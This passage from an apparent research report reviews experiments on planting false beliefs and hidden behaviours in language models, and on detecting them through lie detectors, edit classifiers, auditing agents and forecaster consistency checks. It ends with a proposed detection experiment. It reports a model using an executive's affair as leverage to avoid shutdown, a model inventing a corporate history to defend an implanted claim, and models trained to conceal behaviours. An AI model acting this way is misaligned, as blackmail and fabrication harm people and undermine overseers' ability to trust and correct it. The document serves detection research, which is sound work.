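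With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of document hardly changed the answers to direct questions but greatly increased the claim's spread to indirect ones. Slocum and colleagues conclude that diverse documents force the model to integrate the claim with the rest of its knowledge. That may be right, but more varied documents probably also mention more of the claim's consequences, and the original description already includes some. A model might then answer an "indirect" question from text it was trained on. The same problem affected JNO, which installed a list of consequences along with each edit. Settling the question would require removing a particular consequence from all the documents and testing whether the model still derived it.

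### Whether the claims survive pressure

Making the document-trained models think harder mostly didn't lead them to find the false premise. Slocum and colleagues told both kinds of model that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. The document-trained models' belief in the claims fell only slightly, while the prompted models often went back to the truth.

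Another language model also challenged the models' claims for four turns by pointing out contradictions. On the Kansas vote, the prompted model finally conceded that its account was "problematic", while the document-trained model kept defending the false result with details from the invented description. Longer reasoning hardly helped either. Qwen 3, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, changed sides while reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer.

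Outside evidence from a simulated web search had more effect. Belief in the claims fell substantially when the search returned the true account, but the original model's belief rose about as much when it returned the false one. The result therefore shows mainly that a language model's answers follow the documents in its context. This is another way, besides screening off, that facts supplied in the context can hide a distortion.

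Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to separate true from false statements by the model's internal activity, using ordinary facts unrelated to the implanted claims. Except for the most egregious claims, these classifiers generally labelled the implanted claim true and the fact it replaced false. They did the same for prompted models, even though those models easily abandoned the claims.

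In a stricter test, researchers trained classifiers to pick out the implanted falsehoods themselves in an 8-billion-parameter model with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted, and checked each classifier on a topic it had not seen. The classifiers identified most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. They may have succeeded partly because the documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. When asked whether it had any surprising beliefs, a model often named the implanted claim. An invention that arose by accident would probably lack this association with surprise.

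### What the rough estimates measure

The estimates look most like the probes a tester would use, because the answer is a number and the link to the false claim is indirect. One false claim is that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related by Fibonacci ratios. Its test question asks for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine psychology with quantitative finance. If universities believed the claim, they would presumably offer more of these programmes. The table shows one published answer for each method.

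| Method | Programmes | Revenue | Reasons cite the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document training | 14 | $66 million | Yes |
| Prompting | 23 | $23 million | Yes |
| AlphaEdit | 17 | $23.4 million | No |

The prompted model's answer cites the claim and the edited model's doesn't, but their revenue figures are almost the same. The document-trained model's figure is nearly three times as high, mostly because its enrolments are larger, even though it counts the fewest programmes. One answer from each model and none from the original is too little to tell whether the claim changed any of these numbers.

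The judge's instructions count an answer as false only if it states specific details of the false account. They explicitly exclude an estimate that merely leans in the direction the claim would push it. The judge marks an answer unclear if it contains no details from either account, and unclear answers are left out of the results.

This is a sensible way to avoid reading too much into an answer, but a tester needs almost the opposite. In the toxicity example, inventing the clean trial lowers the probability of a regulator's warning from 0.240 to 0.158. If a predictor returned only 0.158, this judge would have nothing to score. So the results show that a false claim can turn up in a model's reasoning about a distant subject, but not that the model's estimates move by the right amount, or at all.

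### Why implausible claims hold less well

Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions about each claim. On most of the tests, the logarithm of that probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well document training worked. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well.

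Bayes' rule produces a similar pattern. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the documents multiply the odds of any claim by 10,000. A claim with a probability of 10% rises to 99.9%, but one with a probability of one in a million rises only to 1%. A fixed likelihood ratio would make belief an S-shaped function of the prior log-odds, and Slocum and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve. I wouldn't read much into the agreement, because they did not check whether the curve has the steepness that Bayes' rule requires, and they measured the share of answers that fit the claim, not a probability. The comparison also covers only the claim itself, not its effects on answers to related questions.

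A claim that conflicts with a lot of other knowledge also requires more and larger changes to that knowledge. Inverse-cube gravity would alter planetary orbits and tides, and probably the length of the year, unless something else compensated. Slocum and colleagues wrote such long descriptions partly to settle such questions. But no set of documents covers everything, so much of the old knowledge remains and contradicts the claim. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when prompted to criticise a text that stated it. A coherence test has a good chance of detecting a contradiction like that.

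A clean trial of one compound conflicts with very little, so it is closer to the plausible claims, which survived pressure best and which the stricter classifiers often missed. If the same holds for predictors, the inventions that training is least likely to remove are also the ones a network absorbs most completely.

One result from Slocum and colleagues fits Bayes' rule poorly. They added a note to the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The note weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with more or less credible ones made no difference. A Bayesian reader should hardly change its belief after reading a document with such a note, because the document is about as probable whether the claim is true or false, which makes its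 likelihood ratio close to 1. The models apparently learned the content of the documents without using the information about their source.

Scientist AI's labels should prevent this mistake, since its data would record only that somebody made the claim. The experiment suggests that a label in the text is not enough unless the network is also trained to use it. Slocum and colleagues did find one format that blocked the belief. They trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the false claim was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim.

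### Treating a statement in the prompt as known

In-context editing spread false facts better than the weight edits did. But when a model goes along with a statement in its prompt, its answers usually mention where the statement came from, and a predictor with an invented observation would have no reason to do that. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to treat any statement inside a special tag as its own knowledge.

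Sutradhar and Roger had a language model write about 10,000 false claims in 31 subjects, and several hundred documents for each claim used in the main training run. Each document took its claim for granted. In training, the claim came first, inside the tag, and the model learned to predict the document that followed. The main model, built on an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, learned from 1,025 false claims. Sutradhar and Roger also added documents about true claims, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood, and ordinary conversations with an empty or irrelevant tag. They then tested the model on claims absent from its training. In this report's terms, they were trying to teach a network to answer from P(. | E) for any E written in the tag.

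In this study, an answer counts as belief only if the model acts on the claim and never cites the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the reported rate of belief rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, the main model came close to models each trained on thousands of documents about the one claim being tested. It did worse on events after its training data, and it cited the prompt far more often on practical tasks.

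Sutradhar and Roger reduced the citations with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on a claim without mentioning its source. They acknowledge that this could merely have taught the model not to mention the tag. Results from a larger model give some reason to take that concern seriously. That model, with 27 billion parameters and no such reward, acted on the claims in about 90% of cases but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20%, so most of its apparent belief was compliance.

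Sutradhar and Roger also told the models twice that reliable sources contradicted the claim, then measured how often the models still held it at the end. The original model did so 0.6% of the time, compared with 47% after training with the tag and 55% after the additional reinforcement learning. Models trained on documents about the single claim held it even more often.

Given the false statement that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, one model calculated that the company was 28 years old, assuming the year was 2023. Another test falsely stated that Canada's capital is in the Himalayas and asked for the capital's height above sea level. These deductions follow almost with certainty from the false statements, so, like those in RippleEdits and MQuAKE, they provide little evidence about weaker correlations.

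The models' attempts to deal with contrary facts are more useful to a tester. In one question, a model with the false founding date in its tag was told that, according to Apple's own history, the company started in Cupertino in 1976. The model replied that the confusion came from a 2006 rebranding, which it had made up. This resembles the way hepatitis became a more probable explanation for the workers' raised enzymes. But the language model did much more than raise a probability. It supplied a date and a story, which makes it easier to catch because anyone can check whether the rebranding took place.

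Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model internally represented the claims as false. They used a method that translates the activity in a network's middle layers into words, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the ten strongest at each position. After reading a false claim in the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words, compared with 0.01 for a true claim. The trained model averaged 0.01 for both. This is some evidence that the trained model believed the false claims, but training also lowered the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so part of the drop has nothing to do with believing a particular claim. Before the reinforcement learning, the count also didn't predict which claims the model would maintain under pressure.

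In one staged scenario, a stated fact had no clear effect. An email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The 27-billion-parameter model used the affair as leverage in 13 of 120 runs, and in 8 of 120 when the tag included a statement that the scenario was a real deployment. The model rarely suspected a test even without the statement, so there was little suspicion to reduce.

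### Spread to questions that should not change

Training on a false claim also changes answers that conditioning would leave alone.

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured the effect of a single text. They wrote 1,320 short passages, each containing one of 12 keywords that named a colour, a place, a job or a food. For each passage, they took a fresh copy of a model and put the passage into 20 to 40 training batches in a row. They then gave the model unrelated phrases on the same theme and computed

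priming score = average of (probability of the keyword after training / probability before).

In one passage, people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model continued a sentence about polluted water by saying the water was often a muddy brown but could also be vermilion. It also described sand and human skin as vermilion. The effect was much weaker for phrases on other themes, such as jobs.

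The best predictor of the spread was how surprising the keyword had been in its passage. The keyword spread if the model had given it a probability below about one in a thousand, and hardly spread otherwise. Sun and colleagues found the same threshold in three families of models. Three presentations of a passage were enough to produce the pattern, even when they were 20 batches apart. When Sun and colleagues put the passage in the prompt instead of training on it, the link between surprise and spread was much weaker.

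Conditioning also allows larger shifts after a more surprising observation, so the threshold looks roughly Bayesian. But the direction of the spread does not look Bayesian, because a link between joy and vermilion is no evidence about the colour of polluted water. The keyword spread to phrases that shared its theme, much as weight edits spread to facts with similar internal representations.

Just three readings of one passage were enough to cause irrelevant changes in a model, while Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents to get a model to adopt a claim. The two experiments used different models and measures, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a network may show irrelevant changes well before it shows the changes in correlated answers that a tester is looking for.

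A tester can't rely on the irrelevant changes either. Sun and colleagues found that discarding the largest 8% of the weight updates lowered the typical priming score in PaLM 2, a Google model, by 96%, though the model still retained the passage. Rewriting the passages to make the keyword less surprising lowered the score by 75%. They don't know why priming spreads or why discarding the largest updates reduces it.

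Sutradhar and Roger also found that training a model on documents about one false claim made it more likely to rate unrelated invented things as real. They asked models whether each item in a set was real or fictional. The set included invented items, such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River. The original model gave the invented items an average probability of 0.008 of being real. For 25 models that had each trained on documents about one unrelated false claim, the average was 0.343. Their confidence in real things didn't fall. The model trained with the tag gave the invented items a lower average than those 25 models, 0.116.

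The answer to an unrelated question shifted by 34 points, more than the 27-point shift in the toxicity answer. A tester who used questions of this kind as controls would see them fail and conclude that the predictor had some general fault. The tester would be partly right, because training on confident documents about something that never happened seems to have unintentionally taught the models a second false premise, that unfamiliar names usually refer to real things.

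This kind of spread may still be weaker on less closely related questions. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The models shifted less on questions that were further in meaning from the training material, but the training still influenced their behaviour on a task about gender bias.

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) shows that a premise can spread widely even when no document states it. Models trained to use outdated names for birds then answered questions on other subjects as if it were the nineteenth century.

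The result makes sense if the names count as evidence of an unstated fact, the date of the text. Suppose the odds that a text comes from the nineteenth century start at 1 to 10,000, and each outdated name is ten times as probable in such a text as in others. Five independent names would raise the odds to 10 to 1. Answers about medicine or transport would then change too, because they also depend on the date. The data would fit equally well if the writer just liked old bird names, but that would change nothing outside ornithology. The models evidently assigned substantial probability to the nineteenth-century explanation.

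Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to virtual evidence. A tester who searched the training data for a false statement about the date would find only lists of birds. But the effects on other answers were easy to see, because so many answers depend on the century. The models may have been imitating an old book without having any false belief about the date. The effect might also be weaker in a predictor built to estimate probabilities.

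### How the shifts compare with conditioning

Slocum and colleagues, Sutradhar and Roger, and Sun and colleagues all measured how often a false claim or a word appeared where it had not before. None compared the models' probabilities with those that conditioning on the claim would give. Hase and colleagues made that comparison, but for edits to single sentences in a very small model.

When a consequence follows almost directly from a plausible claim, training on documents that state the claim usually changes answers about the consequence too, and a tester who asked about it would notice. When the link is weaker, such as the one from a clean trial to a regulator's warning, these experiments don't show whether the answer changes. The lack of false details in an answer is not evidence that the answer's probability stayed the same.

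The missing experiment would combine the two methods. Researchers could take an artificial world like the one Hase and colleagues built, and train a model on invented documents that say where a woman studied but never mention her occupation. In the earlier example, the probability that she is a politician should rise from 0.13 to 0.69. If 20% of that school's students became politicians instead of 70%, it should rise by only about 0.09. By varying this percentage, researchers could find out how weak a correlation can be before the change can't be distinguished from the model's ordinary errors.

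## Attempts to detect distorted models from their other answers

In the experiments on edits and invented documents, researchers planted a false premise and measured how far it spread. A tester instead starts with a model's answers and has to work out whether something has distorted them. Researchers have tried this on language models that lie, models with edited or implanted facts, and models that forecast events. The attempts differ in whether the tester could use true answers, a reference model, or only the suspect model's own answers.

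### Unrelated questions after a suspected lie

In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. They guessed that a model that had just lied would respond differently to later questions, even ones unrelated to the lie.

1. After the suspected lie, the tester asks a yes-or-no question from a fixed list of 48.
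2. The tester records the reply, resets the conversation to the point just after the suspected lie, and asks the next question.
3. A logistic regression gives each reply a weight, adds up the weights and turns the total into a probability that the earlier answer was a lie.

Of the 48 questions, 24 concern lying (such as whether lying sometimes feels good), 10 are factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?") and 14 have no clear answer, including one in a made-up language. Pacchiardi and colleagues fitted the weights to about 1,800 answers from GPT-3.5, roughly half of them lies it had been prompted to tell. The tester therefore needs true answers to label the training examples, but afterwards uses only the suspected model's replies.

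The table shows how well the detector worked with the same weights throughout. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is chance.

| Setting | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, told to lie about new topics | above 0.99 |
| GPT-3, four versions fine-tuned to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Alpaca and Vicuna, told to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
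| LLaMA (30 billion parameters), four versions fine-tuned to lie | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| LLaMA (7 billion parameters), five versions fine-tuned to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 in role-play with a motive to lie but no instruction | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

Replacing each yes or no answer with the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" raised the last figure to 0.74. This is impressive transfer for such a simple method, and Pacchiardi and colleagues say they don't fully understand it.

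The detector has learned a pattern of replies and doesn't compute how an invented observation would change the answers to correlated questions. If a predictor invents a clean trial, its answers change only on statements correlated with the trial, and Venezuela's location isn't one of them. An honest predictor has no posterior for a question in a made-up language, so there is nothing to compare the answer with.

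The detector seems to respond to a model's tendency to go on lying. Its output correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with how often the model would lie in later replies. When Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced a truthful model's correct answer with a wrong one, the detector still gave a low probability of a lie. It could also raise a false alarm when the model had been told to lie but had not yet answered anything.

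A predictor with an invented observation may have no such tendency, because perhaps no part of the network represents the honest answer. Scientist AI's predictor also keeps no record of earlier queries, so an earlier lie couldn't affect its answer to a follow-up question. Nobody has a collection of predictors known to have invented observations, which would be needed to learn what pattern their replies follow, if any.

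### The same method on newer models

In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving tested the method on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They fitted a new classifier for each model, so their results don't show whether one classifier still transfers between models.

They gave the models trivia questions with prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified. The median for unrelated questions was 0.81, where chance is again 0.5, and more capable models tended to be easier to catch.

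Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 versions of two Qwen models, each with 27 billion parameters, to hide something. One version treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly at mathematics in English. The table compares the median balanced accuracy of three detectors on prompted lies and on these trained models.

| What the detector uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
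|---|---|---|
| Replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Internal activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Internal activity during the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The drop to 0.50 slightly overstates the failure of unrelated questions, because it depends on a threshold that allowed few false alarms. The AUC, which needs no threshold, fell from 0.93 to 0.62. Prompting can also cause the method to fail. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an untrained model to hide the user's gender, the method did little better than chance. It seems to work on models that are lying generally, but not on those that hide one thing and are otherwise truthful. A distorted predictor would be more like the second kind.

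A separate model that read the suspect model's written reasoning scored highest on the trained lies, at 0.82. That comparison is partly circular because the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

A model that has merely learned to produce a false sentence isn't lying, so one group of researchers checked whether their models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. They had found little evidence of such beliefs in seven earlier families of test models. Their questions depended on the belief without mentioning it. For example, they asked a model that denied knowing the user's gender to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, in which the adjective has a feminine form if the speaker is a woman. The model used the feminine form.

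This check comes closer than any of the detectors to looking for a ripple. Averaged over the male and female versions, the hidden belief appeared in 60% of responses to such questions for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. The check required no true answer, because the researchers knew that nothing in the question supported either gender, but they also knew which belief to look for.

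*Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) uses a similar classifier for other purposes. Replies to follow-up questions helped predict whether an answer was correct, which model had produced it, and whether an adversary had influenced the model. This suggests that such replies reveal a lot about a model, but a tester still needs labelled examples of the fault they want to detect.

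### Recognising edited and implanted facts

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes a test for whether someone has edited a single fact in a model. The tester prompts the model for the fact and records the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next words, along with the activity in the last layer. A classifier trained on only 126 examples, half of them edited, then predicts from these records whether the fact was edited.

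The results are F1 scores, which reflect both missed edits and false alarms. Guessing scored about 50. With both kinds of information, the classifier scored between 74 and 98 on edits made with ROME and MEMIT, and between 54 and 81 on edits made with two methods that use a second network. With the output probabilities alone, it scored between 65 and 96 across all four methods.

ROME's edits are probably easy to recognise because they leave the model unnaturally confident. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that GPT-2 XL gave original facts an average probability of 0.045 before editing and edited facts 0.87 afterwards. A predictor that invents a clean trial makes a similar jump, from 0.575 to 1. In both cases, the tester has to ask about the right fact. The classifier uses only the edited fact, not any correlated answer, and it would have nothing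 to detect if the distortion came from virtual evidence.

The tester needs examples of edits, but doesn't need to know whether the fact is true. The examples can come from a model closely related to the one being tested. A classifier trained on edits to the original GPT-2 XL worked almost as well on a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The tester also has to know the editing method, which remains a weakness. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that such classifiers still need training for each method and don't generalise well to others.

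Some researchers have found implanted claims without labelled examples. Slocum and colleagues told document-trained models that their recent training had included something false and asked what it was. The models seldom identified the claim in one reply. They did better when the researchers used a second language model to question them for four turns, without giving it the claim or its subject. The second model used only the tested model's answers, and the researchers used their knowledge of the claim to score the result.

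The models named the implanted claim about equally often when told that the recent training had contained something true, so they apparently weren't recognising a falsehood. Slocum and colleagues conclude that training on thousands of documents about one subject had made it unusually prominent. Marking the documents and mixing in ordinary web pages almost eliminated the models' ability to name the claim unaided, but hardly weakened their belief in it. An observation invented by accident would probably lack that prominence.

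*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test in which the investigator didn't know which behaviour to look for. It used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to disclose it. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many openings for the tested model to continue.

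Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents were much easier to expose, and the same tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. Those trained on example conversations were harder to expose, especially after stronger training against confession. These results are encouraging for methods that only ask questions, since tools that examined the models' internal activity did worse overall. But an investigator can recognise a habit such as flattery in ordinary replies without knowing any particular fact, while a probability of 0.116 for raised liver enzymes looks wrong only to someone who knows that it should be 0.280.

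Methods that examine a network's weights or activity can be far more precise when the tester knows what kind of change to look for. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recovered the new object of an edited fact from the changed weights with up to 99% accuracy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds signs of implanted claims by comparing a model's internal activity before and after training, which requires access to the earlier version. Neither method would have an obvious starting point if the invented observation had developed along with the rest of the network.

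### Consistency checks on forecasters

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built ten coherence tests and a common way to score them. They treat a forecaster's probabilities as prices and calculate the profit a bettor could guarantee. Under their betting rule, a bettor who moves a statement's price from F to p earns log(p/F) if the statement is true and log[(1 − p)/(1 − F)] if it is false.

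Suppose the forecaster gives probability F to T and G to "not T". The bettor moves these to consistent prices, p and 1 − p, and earns

2 log p − log[F(1 − G)] if T is true

2 log(1 − p) − log[(1 − F)G] if T is false.

The guaranteed profit is largest when the two amounts are equal, and it is then

−2 log[ √(F(1 − G)) + √((1 − F)G) ].

The guaranteed profit is zero if F and G add up to 1. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 it is 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the limit for failing a check. In the toxicity example, changing only the target answer leaves 0.026 for "toxic" and 0.70 for "not toxic", so the bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.18. If the predictor has invented the clean trial, the answers are 0.026 and 0.974, so the profit is zero.

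The checks use only the forecaster's own answers. To test whether inconsistency correlates with error, Paleka and colleagues also collected true outcomes for 242 questions from prediction platforms and 1,000 questions based on news articles, all settled in mid-2024. They tested forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. The table gives the correlation, across forecasters, between average guaranteed profit and average Brier score. A high value means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

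| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| A statement and its negation sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

An alternative measure, based on a statistical test, gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.66 for all ten checks. The link is fairly strong overall but unreliable for particular checks. Part of the link reflects ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. All the models are old, and with so few forecasters I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures.

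Consistency would not be a sign of accuracy under a coherent distortion, because the invented observation adds error without adding inconsistency. If the honest probability of toxicity is 0.30, the expected Brier penalty is 0.21 for a predictor that gives that answer and 0.285 for a distorted one that answers 0.026. The distorted predictor does worse than always answering 0.50, which has a penalty of 0.25. Betting against either predictor offers no guaranteed profit, so a tester who judged accuracy by consistency would rate them equally highly.

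Correcting inconsistent answers doesn't necessarily make them more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues replaced a forecaster's answers with the bettor's consistent prices. The forecaster did better on the checks used for the correction, but not reliably on other checks or when compared with the true outcomes. In the toxicity example where only the target answer is changed, the bettor's price for "toxic" is 0.097, which is still far from the honest 0.30 and just low enough for the guardrail to approve the order.

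### The smallest experiment that would test the method

None of the works described here trains a predictor to answer from a hidden invented observation and then has someone try to detect that observation from held-out answers. Sutradhar and Roger came closest to building such a predictor, but they knew each false claim and scored answers that depended on it. Hase and colleagues had exact posteriors, but they too knew what they had edited. Sheshadri and colleagues did not tell their investigator what was hidden, but their models hid behaviours rather than invented observations. A fairly small experiment could combine such a predictor with exact posteriors and an uninformed investigator.

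1. Researchers write a program that simulates 1,000 compounds, using the probabilities in the toxicity example. Because they chose the probabilities, they can compute the honest posterior exactly.
2. They train small honest networks to estimate probabilities from simulated cases.
3. They train conditioned networks in the same way, except that for 200 of the compounds they discard every simulated case without a clean trial. The remaining cases follow P(. | E), so this is what the networks should learn.
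4. They train biased control networks with no invented trial. For the same 200 compounds, these learn from a prior that makes toxicity too improbable, at 2.6%.
5. They draw the true outcomes from the honest posterior and reserve some as held-out answers.
6. They give each testing team one network, without telling the team which kind it is or what E might be.

A team should get only one network at first, because a team with several could compare them with one another. The dataset should also contain genuine clean trials for some of the other compounds. Otherwise, a team could identify a conditioned network just from its certainty about a trial.

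Before handing over the networks, the researchers should check each network's answers against the exact probabilities it was meant to learn. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that a model trained to believe an implanted claim may not actually believe it. Without this check, a team might fail to find an invented observation only because the network never learned it.

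The table shows what the teams should see for the 200 compounds. The researchers would withhold the answers about toxicity itself, since nobody has those in practice.

| Held-out question | Expected true number | Conditioned network | Biased control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal report of a clean trial | 112 | 180 | 145 |
| Raised liver enzymes | 56 | 23 | 23 |
| Regulator's warning | 48 | 32 | 32 |
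| Change of supplier | 70 | 66 | 66 |

The enzyme results would show that something was wrong, because chance would rarely move the true number by more than about 13. Only the journal reports would distinguish a conditioned network from a biased one, and a team would see that difference only if it thought to ask about a trial.

The teams would work in three stages, first with the network's own answers, then with the held-out answers, and finally with a separately trained honest network as a reference. At each stage, a team would give probabilities that its network was honest, biased or conditioned, and name any observation it suspected. The researchers could use the log score on these probabilities to measure how much each new resource helped. Most of the teams could be AI agents, which would make the test easier to repeat on many networks.

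The experiment would include one more kind of network as a check on its method. This network would answer from virtual evidence strong enough to lower toxicity to 2.6%, so its answers should be identical to those of the biased control. If teams could reliably tell the two apart, they would be detecting an accidental trace of how the researchers trained the networks, and their success with the invented clean trials might come from a similar trace.

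If the method worked in this artificial world, researchers could try it on a language model with the tag that Sutradhar and Roger developed. They would hide a false claim in the tag and let testers question the model without seeing the claim. The same model with an empty tag would be a nearly ideal reference, but they would have no exact posterior to check against. They would also have to choose claims whose effects are uncertain but possible to estimate.
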